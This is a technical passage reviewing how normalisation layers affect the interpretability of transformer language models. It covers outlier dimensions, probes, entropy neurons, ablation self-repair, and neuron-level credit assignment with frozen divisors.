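Gating helps only slightly when there is a single stream. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that GatedNorm lowered the loss of an ordinary 28-layer pre-norm design from 1.789 to 1.787.

These gates may remove outliers, but they make the model harder to analyse. Ordinary gains are the same for every token, whereas here $g_i$ is a gate that depends on the input. If two coordinates are both 1 after normalisation, their gates might be 0.9 and 0.05 for one token and 0.05 and 0.9 for another. Analysts therefore can't fold the gate into the next matrix, and they need to record the gate values to rank features reliably within a single token.

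### Measurements taken before normalisation

Outlier dimensions can make cosine similarity misleading. In the residual stream, the vectors (100, 1, 1, 1) and (100, -1, -1, -1) have a similarity of 0.9994. After division and gains of (0.006, 1, 1, 1), the next layer receives about (0.012, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) and (0.012, -0.02, -0.02, -0.02), which have a similarity of -0.79.

The gain causes all of this difference, since dividing a vector by a positive number doesn't change its direction. If software folds the gains into the next matrix, the stored "normalised" vectors still have the outlier at its full relative size, and their similarity is still 0.9994. The analyst then has to multiply them by the original gains before comparing them. Each module has its own gains, so the same pair of tokens can have somewhat different similarities for different modules.

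Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising instead: subtracting each dimension's mean over a corpus and dividing by its standard deviation. After this, word similarities agreed better with human judgements in nearly all layers, and an apparent decline in quality in late layers disappeared. Subtracting the mean alone was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because the outliers there are large and also vary. Standardising is convenient when the gains are hard to access, but it gives every dimension equal weight, including those that barely affect the next layer.

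Methods based on variance, such as principal component analysis, usually subtract the mean first. This removes a perfectly constant outlier from the analysis, even though the outlier still sets every divisor. An outlier that is only roughly constant can dominate the analysis. In Llama 2 7B, the two massive values on the first token have standard deviations of 141 and 83 across inputs. If the other 4,094 coordinates have standard deviations of 0.5, those two account for about 96% of the variance of that token's vector. But fixing them at their averages left the model's perplexity unchanged, so nearly all the variance the method would describe has no effect on perplexity.

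The problem is milder over ordinary samples of tokens. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the largest dimension accounted for about 9% of the total variance on average, and between 1% and 17% depending on the model. The top five accounted for about 19%. To guard against outliers, the study caps the five dimensions with the most variance at three standard deviations and repeats its calculations, a check that is easy to copy.

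Probes are simple classifiers that researchers train to read a property from activations, such as whether a statement is true. A linear probe can adjust its weights to compensate for fixed gains, but not for a divisor that changes from token to token. In the table of four coordinates, a probe that reads the second coordinate of the raw stream gives a score of 1 in every row, although the next layer receives anything from 0.02 to 1. The probe would correctly detect the feature but would not show that its effect varies fiftyfold.

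Most probes also penalise large weights, which favours outlier dimensions. To move the probe's score by 1, a coordinate that varies by 5 needs a weight of 0.2, while one that varies by 1 needs a weight of 1. The penalty on the squared weight is therefore 25 times smaller for the outlier, and the probe will tend to rely on it if it is even loosely related to the property. If the gain on that coordinate is 0.006, high accuracy is poor evidence that the next layer reads the property there. Training the probe on the vector after division and gains avoids both problems, and comparing its weights with those of a probe trained on the raw stream would show how much the outliers had distorted the raw-stream probe.

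## Entropy neurons and self-repair: effects that pass through the final divisor

Some neurons in a model's last layer add long vectors to the residual stream that hardly affect any logit directly. Direct logit attribution scores these neurons near zero, yet removing one changes the predictions, because its output makes the final divisor larger and so shrinks every logit. The divisor also makes ablation results harder to interpret, because removing a component often makes the divisor smaller, which enlarges the other components' contributions and partly masks the effect of the removal.

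### Long output vectors with little direct effect

Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, came across such neurons while drawing diagrams of how information moves through GPT-2 Medium. In each of the last six layers, at least one neuron was among the 100 most active more than 85% of the time. Some of these neurons had exceptionally long output vectors, but multiplying the vectors by the unembedding gave a nearly even spread over the vocabulary. A few of the vectors' entries were very large, which helps create the outlier dimensions described earlier. Katz and Belinkov suggested that the neurons might add a constant bias to the stream, but did not test this by intervening on them.

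Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues independently found a neuron of this kind and named the type entropy neurons in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024). Neuron 945 in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium has one of the longest output vectors in the model, but its effect on the logits varies less between tokens than that of any other neuron. Training penalised large weights (weight decay), so a vector this long probably does something useful. When the researchers fixed the neuron's activation at increasingly high values, the final divisor rose steeply and the predictions became less certain, but the rank of the correct token hardly changed.

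They cautioned that forcing an activation to an unusual value doesn't show what the neuron does on ordinary text, and that a higher activation sometimes made the model more certain instead of less. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) took up the first problem and worked out the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*.

They looked for neurons with a long output vector $w$ and a low value of

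$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(w) = \mathrm{Var}_t\!\left(\frac{u_t^{\top} w}{\lVert u_t\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}\right)$$

where $u_t$ is the row of the unembedding for token $t$, with the gain folded in, and the variance runs over the whole vocabulary. The formula uses the variance because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A neuron matters directly only if it raises some logits more than others. In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, six neurons stood out.

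### The unembedding's near-null space

GPT-2 Small's unembedding nearly erases about a dozen directions in the residual stream, although it maps 768 coordinates to 50,257 logits and so could preserve them all. Stolfo and colleagues identified these directions using singular value decomposition, which finds 768 perpendicular directions and gives each a singular value, the factor by which the matrix stretches a vector along it. The values fall sharply to almost zero at around the 755th direction, so a vector along any of the directions after that has almost no effect on the logits, however long it is. They call these directions an effective null space, and the six neurons' output vectors lie almost entirely within it.

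The divisor, however, counts all directions equally. If a neuron adds the vector $v$ to the stream $x$ (both with their means removed), the squared length becomes

$$\lVert x + v\rVert^2 = \lVert x\rVert^2 + 2\,x^{\top}v + \lVert v\rVert^2$$

Suppose the stream has length 4, and a neuron adds a vector of length 3 at right angles to it, within the null space. The new length is 5, so the divisor grows by a quarter. For a vocabulary of three tokens, leaving out the normalisation's bias and $\epsilon$:

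| | Without the neuron | With the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the stream | 4 | 5 |
| Logits | 5, 2.5, 0 | 4, 2, 0 |
| Probabilities | 0.918, 0.075, 0.006 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 |
| Entropy | 0.30 | 0.44 |

Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread, so the rise means the model has become less confident. The tokens stay in the same order of probability. The neuron raises the loss slightly, from 0.09 to 0.14, if the first token is correct, but lowers it from 5.09 to 4.14 if the third is correct.

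The middle term of the formula may also explain why a higher activation sometimes made GPT-2 Medium more certain. If the stream has a component of -3 along the neuron's direction, adding 2 leaves -1, and the stream gets shorter. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the second-to-last layer that lowers the divisor and the entropy when its activation rises. Its output vector points almost opposite to that of neuron 945 (cosine similarity -0.886). So one of these neurons can raise or lower the model's confidence on a given token, depending on what else is in the stream.

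### Total effect and direct effect

To measure how much of a neuron's influence passes through the divisor, Stolfo and colleagues ablated each neuron twice, once with the divisor free to change and once with it frozen. Let $x$ be the final residual stream, and replace the activation $a_i$ of neuron $i$ with its average $\bar a_i$:

$$x^{-i} = x + (\bar a_i - a_i)\,w_i$$

The total effect is the average absolute change in the loss $\mathcal{L}$ when LayerNorm recomputes its divisor:

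$$\mathrm{TE}(i) = \mathbb{E}\,\Big|\mathcal{L}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(x)\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(x^{-i})\big)\Big|$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tokens. The direct effect is the same, except that the ablated stream keeps the divisor of the original one:

$$\mathrm{DE}(i) = \mathbb{E}\,\left|\mathcal{L}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(x)\big) - \mathcal{L}\!\left(W_U\!\left[g \odot \frac{x^{-i} - \mu(x^{-i})}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \epsilon}} + b\right]\right)\right|$$

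The value $1 - \mathrm{DE}/\mathrm{TE}$, where DE is a neuron's direct effect and TE its total effect, estimates the share of the total effect that depends on the divisor. A neuron with a total effect of 0.10 and a direct effect of 0.02 scores 0.8. The score isn't a true share, because both effects are averages of absolute values. If the change in the divisor partly cancels the direct effect, DE is larger than TE and the score is negative.

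The researchers compared the six entropy neurons with 100 randomly chosen ones over 25,600 tokens of web text. The direct and total effects differed substantially for the entropy neurons but not significantly for the random ones. For some entropy neurons, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. Across the whole last layer, the neurons with the largest part of their output vector in the null space had the highest ratios. The experiment addresses the first reservation about the earlier study because it replaced activations that occur on ordinary text with their averages.

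LLaMA2 7B has a similar group of neurons, though it uses RMSNorm and is far larger. The researchers treated the 40 directions with the smallest singular values, about 1% of the total, as the null space of the unembedding matrix. Some neurons in the last layer add vectors mostly within this space and act largely through the divisor. Ablating them changed the prediction entropy but rarely changed which token was most likely.

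The divisor accounts for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. One possible cause of this difference is dropout, which randomly zeroes activations during training and so encourages a model to store information redundantly. Of two otherwise identical versions of Pythia 160M, the one trained with dropout had smaller singular values, especially among the last ten or so. This shows that dropout can enlarge the null space, but the researchers did not test whether it also produces more entropy neurons.

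### What entropy neurons do on repeated text

One of the six, neuron 2378, seems to limit the loss from confident mistakes. When Stolfo and colleagues stopped its activation from rising above its average, the loss fell slightly on tokens that GPT-2 Small predicted correctly but rose on tokens where it was confidently wrong. In one example, the model wrongly gave "otherapy" a high probability of following "Mes", and the neuron's activation limited the rise in loss.

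Repeated text is a good test of this, because a model that recognises a repetition can become very confident about the next token. The researchers took passages of 100 tokens and repeated each one. During the second copy, both the loss and the entropy fell, and the activations of four of the six neurons changed substantially. The researchers then capped each neuron's activation during the second copy at its average from the first. Capping neuron 2378 cut the entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron had been making the model much less certain.

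They also traced the signal to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. The researchers disabled three of these heads by making them attend only to the first token. Disabling one of them substantially lowered the activation of neuron 2378. Disabling either of the other two alone made little difference, but disabling all three brought the activation close to its level during the first copy. The results were similar for naturally occurring repetitions in web text.

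Neuron 2378 would lose most of its effect without a normalisation layer. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes the entropy neurons of GPT-2 Medium as disabled once its normalisation layers are removed.

### Later tests of entropy neurons

*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) reports neurons with low LogitVar and a large null-space component in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Phi-1.5 and Pythia 1.4B, as well as in GPT-2. In Llama 3 8B, these neurons have shorter output vectors than the model's other neurons, so a search that starts from the longest vectors, as earlier searches did, could miss them.

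The researchers also tested whether these neurons limit copying from the prompt. They gave the models a false statement followed by its unfinished repeat, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer came from the prompt, the model's own knowledge or neither. In Phi-1.5, replacing the activations of 12 neurons with their averages changed the source of about 1% of the answers, more than almost any of 100 random sets of neurons did. In Llama 3 8B, 6.2% of the answers that had come from neither source switched to copying the prompt, compared with 0.2% for random sets.

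These switches are weaker evidence about the divisor than they seem, because the models always gave their top-ranked token, and dividing all the logits by the same number can't change which is highest. LayerNorm's bias is added after the division, so it can change which token ranks first when the logits are close, but Llama 3 and Mistral use RMSNorm, which has no bias. In those two models, the changed answers must come from the neurons' small remaining direct effects. The result also depends heavily on the replacement value. In Llama 3 8B, using the average changed 0.5% of answers, while using a value three standard deviations higher changed 99.5%. The larger figure is probably due more to how far that value is from normal than to what the neurons usually do.

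It is also unclear whether entropy neurons explain why confidence changes after post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared the ten strongest entropy neurons in base models with those in their post-trained versions, and found that most were the same neurons, with very similar weights in both. It concludes that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. But neurons with similar weights can still activate differently, and a neuron that fires twice as strongly adds a vector twice as long. Comparing the activations, or the final divisors, on the same text would show whether this happens.

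### How removing a component enlarges the rest

When researchers ablate part of a model, later parts often change in ways that make up for some of the loss, which is known as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied it by ablating single attention heads in several families of models, on text like the models' training data. They mostly used resample ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on an unrelated passage.

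For each token, they compared the change in the head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit, measured with the original divisor, with the actual change in that logit. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. When they froze the output of every later component and let only the final divisor change, a significant part of the lost logit still came back, although they had expected later heads and MLPs to account for nearly all of the self-repair.

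The formula shows why. Let $\ell$ be the correct token's logit, $\Delta d$ the change in the head's direct contribution, and $s$ and $s'$ the final divisors before and after the ablation. If nothing else changes and the divisor stays at $s$, the new logit is $\ell + \Delta d$. The new divisor multiplies this by $s/s'$, so the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\ell = \left(\frac{s}{s'} - 1\right)\ell + \frac{s}{s'}\,\Delta d$$

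Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15, and removing the head shrinks the divisor enough to make $s/s'$ equal to 1.02. The first term is then 0.30 and the second is -0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21, less than half of the head's contribution, although no other component has changed its output. A 2% change in the divisor can offset this much of the loss because it rescales the whole logit, which is much larger than the head's share.

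The divisor usually shrinks because a head's output tends to point partly the same way as the rest of the stream, particularly when several components support the same token. Removing the output shortens the stream, and a replacement from an unrelated passage is unlikely to restore the length. Rushing and Nanda checked this for one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct contribution was largest:

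| Replacement for the head's output | Share of tokens where the divisor shrank |
|---|---|
| Output from an unrelated passage | 90.66% |
| Average output | 98.75% |
| Zero | 100% |

Pythia-160M runs each layer's attention heads and MLP in parallel, so only the final LayerNorm comes after a last-layer head. Any self-repair must therefore come from the LayerNorm's divisor. Replacing another last-layer head's output with zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token. An analyst relying on this ablation would conclude that the head had been lowering that logit.

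### How much of the recovery comes from the divisor

Rushing and Nanda's headline figure of about 30% is the repair due to LayerNorm as a share of the head's direct contribution. They calculated this share for each token, limited it to between 0 and 100%, and averaged it over each head's top 2% of tokens. The average was around 30% in many layers of many models. One passage in the paper instead calls the figure a share of self-repair, which can be a different number. If a head contributes 0.5, total self-repair is 0.3 and LayerNorm supplies 0.15 of that repair, then LayerNorm's repair is 30% of the head's contribution and 50% of self-repair.

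Without the limits, a few extreme ratios dominate the average. With them, an average of 30% could mean that LayerNorm restores 30% of the contribution on every token, or all of it on 30% of tokens and none on the rest. The researchers treat the average as a sign that the effect is substantial, not as a precise estimate.

Total self-repair varies greatly between prompts. For some heads in Pythia-410M, it ranged from almost nothing to more than the head had contributed, and for others the head's direct contribution hardly predicted the effect of removing it. Besides the divisor, self-repair also comes from some MLP neurons that partly cancel a head's output and stop doing so when the head is removed. These neurons differ from prompt to prompt, and in one test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to self-repair on more than 16% of tokens.

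Two studies from late 2026 found a smaller role for normalisation. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Mary". They measured the gap between the logits of the two names and replaced the outputs of the heads that retrieve the answer with zero. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten of these heads set off 0.97 logits of repair:

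| Source of the repair | Logits |
|---|---|
| Heads that normally hold the answer down did so less | 0.32 |
| Other heads and MLPs changed their contributions | 0.51 |
| Final normalisation | about 0.14 |

Normalisation never supplied more than 0.21 logits, and it made the damage slightly worse once the researchers had removed more than about 140 heads.

The choice of measure explains part of the difference from Rushing and Nanda's results. A smaller divisor also enlarges the logits of rival tokens. In the example with a logit of 15, suppose a rival has a logit of 5 and the head doesn't affect it directly. The correct token's logit falls by 0.21 and the rival's rises by 0.10, so the gap between them shrinks by 0.31. With a frozen divisor, the correct token's logit and the gap would both fall by 0.50. Self-repair is therefore 0.29 by Rushing and Nanda's measure but only 0.19 for the gap, and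 the gap determines which of the two tokens is more likely. In GPT-2 XL the gap was only about 4.5 logits to begin with, so a smaller divisor would add less to it.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, used pairs of true and false statements that differed in one fact. They moved the activations of one or two key neurons towards their values on the opposite statement and measured how later neurons responded. Changes in the final divisor explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, and in half of the cases would have worked against it. They checked one compensating neuron in each of three models.

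They attribute the compensation to opposition already present in the intact model. Some later neurons always oppose the key neurons' signal, so they oppose it less when it weakens. The heads that suppressed the correct name in GPT-2 XL behaved the same way. But Ahmad and colleagues warn that their low figure for normalisation does not apply to deletion. Swapping an activation replaces it with another vector and can even increase the residual stream's norm, whereas deletion usually reduces it. Their result limits the divisor's role in swapping experiments. It does not undermine the Pythia-160M result, because the divisor was the only possible cause there.

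### Ranking by direct effect or by ablation

Entropy neurons rank near the bottom by direct effect. Ablation can find them, but only with a suitable measure of the output. Accuracy hardly changes, because the top token usually stays the same. The average loss can also hide them. In the three-token example, suppose the first token is correct 94% of the time and the third 6%. The neuron slightly raises the loss when the first token is correct and greatly lowers it when the third is correct. Weighted by frequency, these effects almost exactly cancel, so removing the neuron leaves the average loss nearly unchanged. The average absolute change is about 0.11, which is why the total effect uses absolute values. Recording the change in entropy would also reveal the neuron.

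Self-repair makes ablation understate the contributions of other components. Suppose two heads each contribute 0.5 to a logit of 15, but removing the second also shrinks the divisor by about 2%. Direct logit attribution ranks them equally. Ablation gives the first a score of 0.5 and the second 0.21, although the second head's output is no less useful to the prediction.

Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is usually tolerable for researchers who only want to know which components matter for a task, because a few components tend to matter far more than the rest and still stand out after partial repair. The risk is greater for borderline components and for comparisons between models. When Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues removed heads with a combined direct contribution of 0.5 logits, the logit gap between the names fell by about 0.38 in Pythia-12B but rose by about 0.05 in Pythia-410M. Judged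 by ablation alone, the heads in the smaller model would look slightly harmful. Most of that repair came from other heads, so correcting for the divisor would not fix the ranking.

Rushing and Nanda recommend either freezing the normalisation during ablation or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the stream's length the most. Freezing gives both heads in the example a score of 0.5, but it would also remove most of an entropy neuron's effect. It is better to ablate each component once with the divisor free and once with it frozen, as Stolfo and colleagues did, and to report both results. A large difference doesn't by itself show whether changing the divisor is part of the component's function or a side effect of removing it. Replacing activations with their averages helps to distinguish these cases, because it keeps any constant contribution, like that of a residual sink. If the divisor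 still changes from token to token in a way that lowers the loss, as it does for neuron 2378, an analyst should count that change as part of the neuron's contribution.

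## Assigning credit to neurons through a normalisation layer

Ablating a neuron measures its effect directly, but each neuron needs its own run of the model, and the MLPs of Llama 3.1 8B contain 458,752 neurons. Researchers therefore often use derivatives to estimate the effects of all the neurons at once. Normalisation complicates this, because the components' credits sum to zero, whatever the output, if they include each component's effect on the divisor. Most current methods avoid this by holding the divisor constant. They can then properly credit a weak activation that a small divisor enlarges, but they give no credit for changing the divisor.

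### Tracing a circuit of neurons

Arora and colleagues used a frozen divisor to look for circuits, small sets of neurons that account for a behaviour. Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has", and they measured this preference as the difference between the two logits. They paired each sentence with one whose subject was singular instead of plural, or the reverse, such as "The secretary near the cars". For each of four sentence patterns, they chose neurons using 300 pairs and tested those neurons on 40 other pairs.

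They first ran the model on both sentences and stored every neuron's activation. A backward pass then computed how the logit difference $m$ would respond to a small change in each activation. If $v(x)$ is a neuron's activation on the sentence $x$ and $v(x')$ is its activation on the partner sentence, the neuron's credit is

$$\big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

averaged over the pairs. When there is no partner sentence, $v(x)$ takes the place of the difference. The researchers kept the neurons with the highest credits, replaced every other neuron's activation with its average, and checked how much of the logit difference survived.

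The backward pass modifies the ordinary gradient by treating each RMSNorm's divisor, the attention weights and the sigmoid inside SiLU as constants, and by halving the derivative where a gated neuron multiplies its gate value by its up value. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) independently developed the same method and described it in *RelP*, short for relevance patching.

Freezing the divisor changes only the derivatives, so the model's predictions stay the same. An analyst can apply the linear version separately to each part of a sum and see what each part contributes, as in direct logit attribution. He, Ge and colleagues (2024) explain this benefit in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which traces circuits in a small model trained on the board game Othello. Arora and colleagues froze divisors only to choose the neurons,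 then tested their choices in the original model, which recomputes every divisor.

### The derivative of RMSNorm

Let $x$ be a vector with $n$ coordinates and $r$ its divisor, and leave out the gain and $\epsilon$. RMSNorm returns $y_i = x_i/r$. Changing one coordinate $x_k$ changes its own numerator and also the divisor that all the coordinates share. Since $r^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j x_j^2$, the divisor changes at the rate $x_k/(nr)$, and the quotient rule gives

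$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_k} = \frac{\delta_{ik}}{r} - \frac{x_i x_k}{n r^3}$$

where $\delta_{ik}$ is 1 if $i = k$ and 0 otherwise. Because $nr^2$ is the squared length of $x$, this simplifies to

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x} = \frac{1}{r}\left(I - uu^{\top}\right), \qquad u = \frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

The matrix $I - uu^{\top}$ removes the part of a vector that points along $x$. A change along $x$ only makes $x$ longer or shorter, and normalisation cancels that.

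Now suppose that $x$ is a sum of components, such as the outputs of different neurons, and that the next layer reads $y$ along a direction $c$, so the output is $c^{\top}y$. Gradient-times-input, a standard way to assign credit, multiplies each component $v$ by the derivative:

$$\text{credit}(v) = \frac{1}{r}\,c^{\top}\left(I - uu^{\top}\right)v$$

The components add up to $x$, so their credits add up to $\frac{1}{r}c^{\top}(I - uu^{\top})x$, which is zero because $uu^{\top}x = x$. With a frozen divisor, the derivative is $I/r$ and the credit is $c^{\top}v/r$, so the credits add up to $c^{\top}x/r$, which is the output. The same argument works for LayerNorm after subtracting each component's mean, except that the bias adds an amount to the output that belongs to no component.

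Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions gives a quick way to check such sums. If multiplying a function's input by $\alpha$ multiplies its output by $\alpha^k$, the gradient-times-input credits add up to $k$ times the output. RMSNorm has $k = 0$, and RMSNorm with a frozen divisor has $k = 1$. A gated MLP with a frozen sigmoid multiplies two linear functions of its input, so $k = 2$ and the credits would add up to twice the output. Arora and colleagues use this result to justify halving the gated MLP's derivative.

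Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) proved a version that includes $\epsilon$ in *XAI for Transformers*. When gradient-times-input passes back through LayerNorm, the total credit is multiplied by $\epsilon/(\sigma^2 + \epsilon)$. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, about a hundred-thousandth of the total remains. Individual credits can still be large if positive and negative ones cancel. In a transformer, the residual stream bypasses the normalisation layers before attention and the MLPs, so credits for the input tokens need not cancel exactly. But every path to the logits passes through the final normalisation, so the credits for the components that sum to the final residual stream do cancel, apart from the small effect of $\epsilon$.

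### One vector, three sets of credits

For example, the components $a = (3, 0)$ and $b = (0, 4)$ sum to $(3, 4)$. RMSNorm divides this sum by its root mean square, $\sqrt{12.5} \approx 3.54$, and returns $(0.849, 1.131)$. The next layer uses only the first coordinate, so its output is 0.849.

| Method | Credit for $a$ | Credit for $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen divisor | 0.849 | 0 | 0.849 |
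| Gradient-times-input | 0.543 | -0.543 | 0 |
| Single ablation | 0.849 | -0.566 | 0.283 |

Freezing the divisor suits an analyst who wants to know where the output came from, given this token's scale. The first coordinate came entirely from $a$, so $a$ gets all the credit for it. Credit assigned this way is the direct effect that Stolfo and colleagues measured for entropy neurons.

Gradient-times-input gives the output's response to small proportional changes. Making $a$ 1% larger raises the output by about 0.0054, and making $b$ 1% larger lowers it by about the same amount. Making both 1% larger leaves the output unchanged, so the credits have to cancel. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), Arras, Puri and colleagues also say that gradient methods explain the derivatives of a logit, not the logit itself.

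Ablation measures how the output changes when a component is removed. Without $b$, the divisor falls from 3.54 to 2.12 and the output rises to 1.414, so $b$ had been lowering the output by 0.566. The effects of ablating each component don't add up to the output, because each ablation removes a single component from the complete vector.

Multiplying both components by 0.01 leaves all three sets of credits almost unchanged, provided $\epsilon$ is small. Each method can therefore recover a weak feature that normalisation later enlarges. The methods differ on $b$, which affects the output only through the divisor. Gradient-times-input and ablation capture this effect, but freezing the divisor leaves it out.

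The two derivative-based credits have a simple relationship:

$$\text{gradient credit} = \text{frozen credit} - \frac{u^{\top}v}{\lVert x\rVert} \times \text{output}$$

The fraction is the component's share of the vector's length. Here $a$ supplies 36% and $b$ supplies 64%, so gradient-times-input subtracts 0.306 from $a$'s credit and 0.543 from $b$'s.

The deduction can matter even for a component with a tiny share, because it scales with the whole output. Suppose a neuron contributes 0.02 to a logit of 15 and supplies 0.1% of the stream's length. Gradient-times-input deducts 0.015, which leaves a quarter of the neuron's credit. If the neuron instead contributes 0.02 to a logit difference of 3, the deduction is 0.003. Credits for a logit difference therefore usually depend less on how the method treats the final divisor than credits for a single logit do.

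### Evidence for freezing the divisor

Ali and colleagues introduced the frozen divisor as a rule for layer-wise relevance propagation. This family of methods distributes the model's output backwards as credit, layer by layer, keeping the total the same in each layer. Their rule treats LayerNorm's divisor as a constant, and a companion rule does the same for attention weights. Each rule takes one extra call in PyTorch, which stops derivatives from flowing through the frozen quantity.

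They also tested the two rules separately. They replaced all the tokens in a text with a placeholder, restored the original tokens in order of credit, and recorded how quickly the probability of the correct class rose. For images and molecules, they added parts of a graph instead. Averaged over the nine datasets, the scores (where higher is better) were:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 0.728 |
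| Attention weights frozen | 0.737 |
| Divisor frozen | 0.777 |
| Both frozen | 0.783 |

Freezing the divisor alone gave about 90% of the total improvement. This is the best evidence that the treatment of normalisation matters in practice, since RelP combines the frozen divisor with several other changes. But the models were classifiers and the credit went to parts of the input, so the result may not fully apply to neurons in language models.

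Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP's credits for internal components with the results of activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value on another prompt and measures the change in the output. They used 100 pairs of prompts in which the model had to identify which of two people received an object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP's credits had a correlation of 0.956 with the measured effects, compared with 0.006 for credits from ordinary derivatives. RelP also did better in the other seven models they tested, though its advantage was smaller for attention outputs.

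Predictions of these effects are more accurate with the divisor frozen, even though activation patching lets it change, possibly because patching swaps one natural vector for another of similar length. Suppose (5, 0) replaces (3, 4). Both vectors have length 5, so the divisor stays at 3.54 and the output rises by 0.566. The frozen divisor predicts exactly this change, while the ordinary derivative predicts 0.905. Deleting $b$ from (3, 4) instead makes the vector much shorter, and the ordinary derivative is then more accurate. The output again rises by 0.566, but the frozen divisor predicts no change and the ordinary derivative predicts 0.543. A frozen divisor should therefore be more reliable for predicting swaps than deletions. This can explain only part of RelP's advantage, which also depends on its frozen attention weights and activation functions.

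RelP does not always have this advantage. Arora and colleagues also tested it on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where circuits are made of whole attention heads and MLPs. Across five tasks in Llama 3.1, RelP's average error was 0.08, the same as that of a method based on ordinary derivatives. RelP matched or beat that method on three tasks and did worse on two.

AttnLRP, a 2024 method from the same family, changes how credit passes through attention. Where an attention weight multiplies a value, it splits the credit equally between them instead of giving it all to the value. Arras and colleagues report that it did better than the rules of Ali and colleagues in its developers' own tests. They also note that methods of this kind tend to hold the divisor constant. If AttnLRP does this, it would recover enlarged weak features but miss effects on the divisor. Arras and colleagues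 suggest checking the rules of Ali and colleagues by setting all the model's biases to zero, after which the credits for the input tokens should add up to the logit. AttnLRP may fail this check because its rule for the softmax in attention doesn't preserve the total.

### How few neurons the circuit needs

Arora and colleagues judged their circuits by two measures. Faithfulness is the share of the logit difference that remains when only the circuit's neurons keep their real activations. Completeness is the share that remains when only the circuit's neurons are set to their average activations, so lower is better. Circuits of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect scores on both measures.

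The count treats the same neuron at two token positions as two neurons. In the circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", neuron 12056 in layer 19 appears at the subject, the preposition and the last noun. The number of distinct neurons is therefore somewhat below 200, out of more than 450,000.

Earlier studies found that neuron circuits were much larger. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of the same behaviour in Pythia-70M, while about 100 sparse-autoencoder features explained most of it. The difference probably comes largely from what each study counted as a neuron. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons used the coordinates of an MLP's output, which mix the contributions of all its neurons. When they used these coordinates in Llama 3.1 8B, the circuits were about a hundred times larger. They found a similar gap in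 the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

RelP found smaller circuits than integrated gradients, which averages the derivative over several steps between the partner sentence's activation and the original one. This is surprising, because if only one neuron changes along this path, the average derivative times the change in activation equals the true effect of swapping that neuron, including its effect on every divisor. One explanation is that Arora and colleagues used only 10 steps, which may be too few for an accurate average. Another is that the test replaces nearly all the neurons at once, so the effect of changing one neuron while the rest stay fixed may not predict the result well.

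The completeness result is fairly strong evidence against a hidden backup for this behaviour. If many weakly active neurons outside the circuit also distinguished singular from plural subjects, some of the logit difference should have remained without the circuit. But subject-verb agreement in short template sentences is a simple task, and the result may not hold for harder tasks.

The selection step could also miss a feature spread over many neurons. In a second experiment, the researchers traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They kept neurons whose credit was at least 0.5% of the sum of the top five logits. If those logits averaged 15, the threshold would be 0.375. This would exclude all 100 neurons of the hidden feature in the SoLU example, because each contributes only 0.02. Credits computed with a frozen divisor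 are additive, so an analyst who suspects such a feature can sum its neurons' credits before applying the threshold.

For the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed. The researchers chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. They multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor in the unmodified model. For five of the six groups, this changed the top prediction, and suppressing the Texas group led the model to name capitals of other states. Changing a single neuron, 8079 in layer 23, could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. These interventions let the divisors change, so they are better evidence than the credits, though only for the neurons the researchers chose by hand.

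The six groups match those that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 using attribution graphs. These graphs describe how the model processes a prompt in terms of features from cross-layer transcoders, which are sparse replacements for the model's MLPs. The method freezes the attention weights and the normalisation divisors, so that each feature's effect on later ones is linear. It can therefore give credit to a faint feature that normalisation enlarges, but it leaves out the feature's effect on the divisor. The agreement between the two studies supports the overall account of how models answer such questions, but it can't test the effect of freezing the divisor, because both studies froze it.

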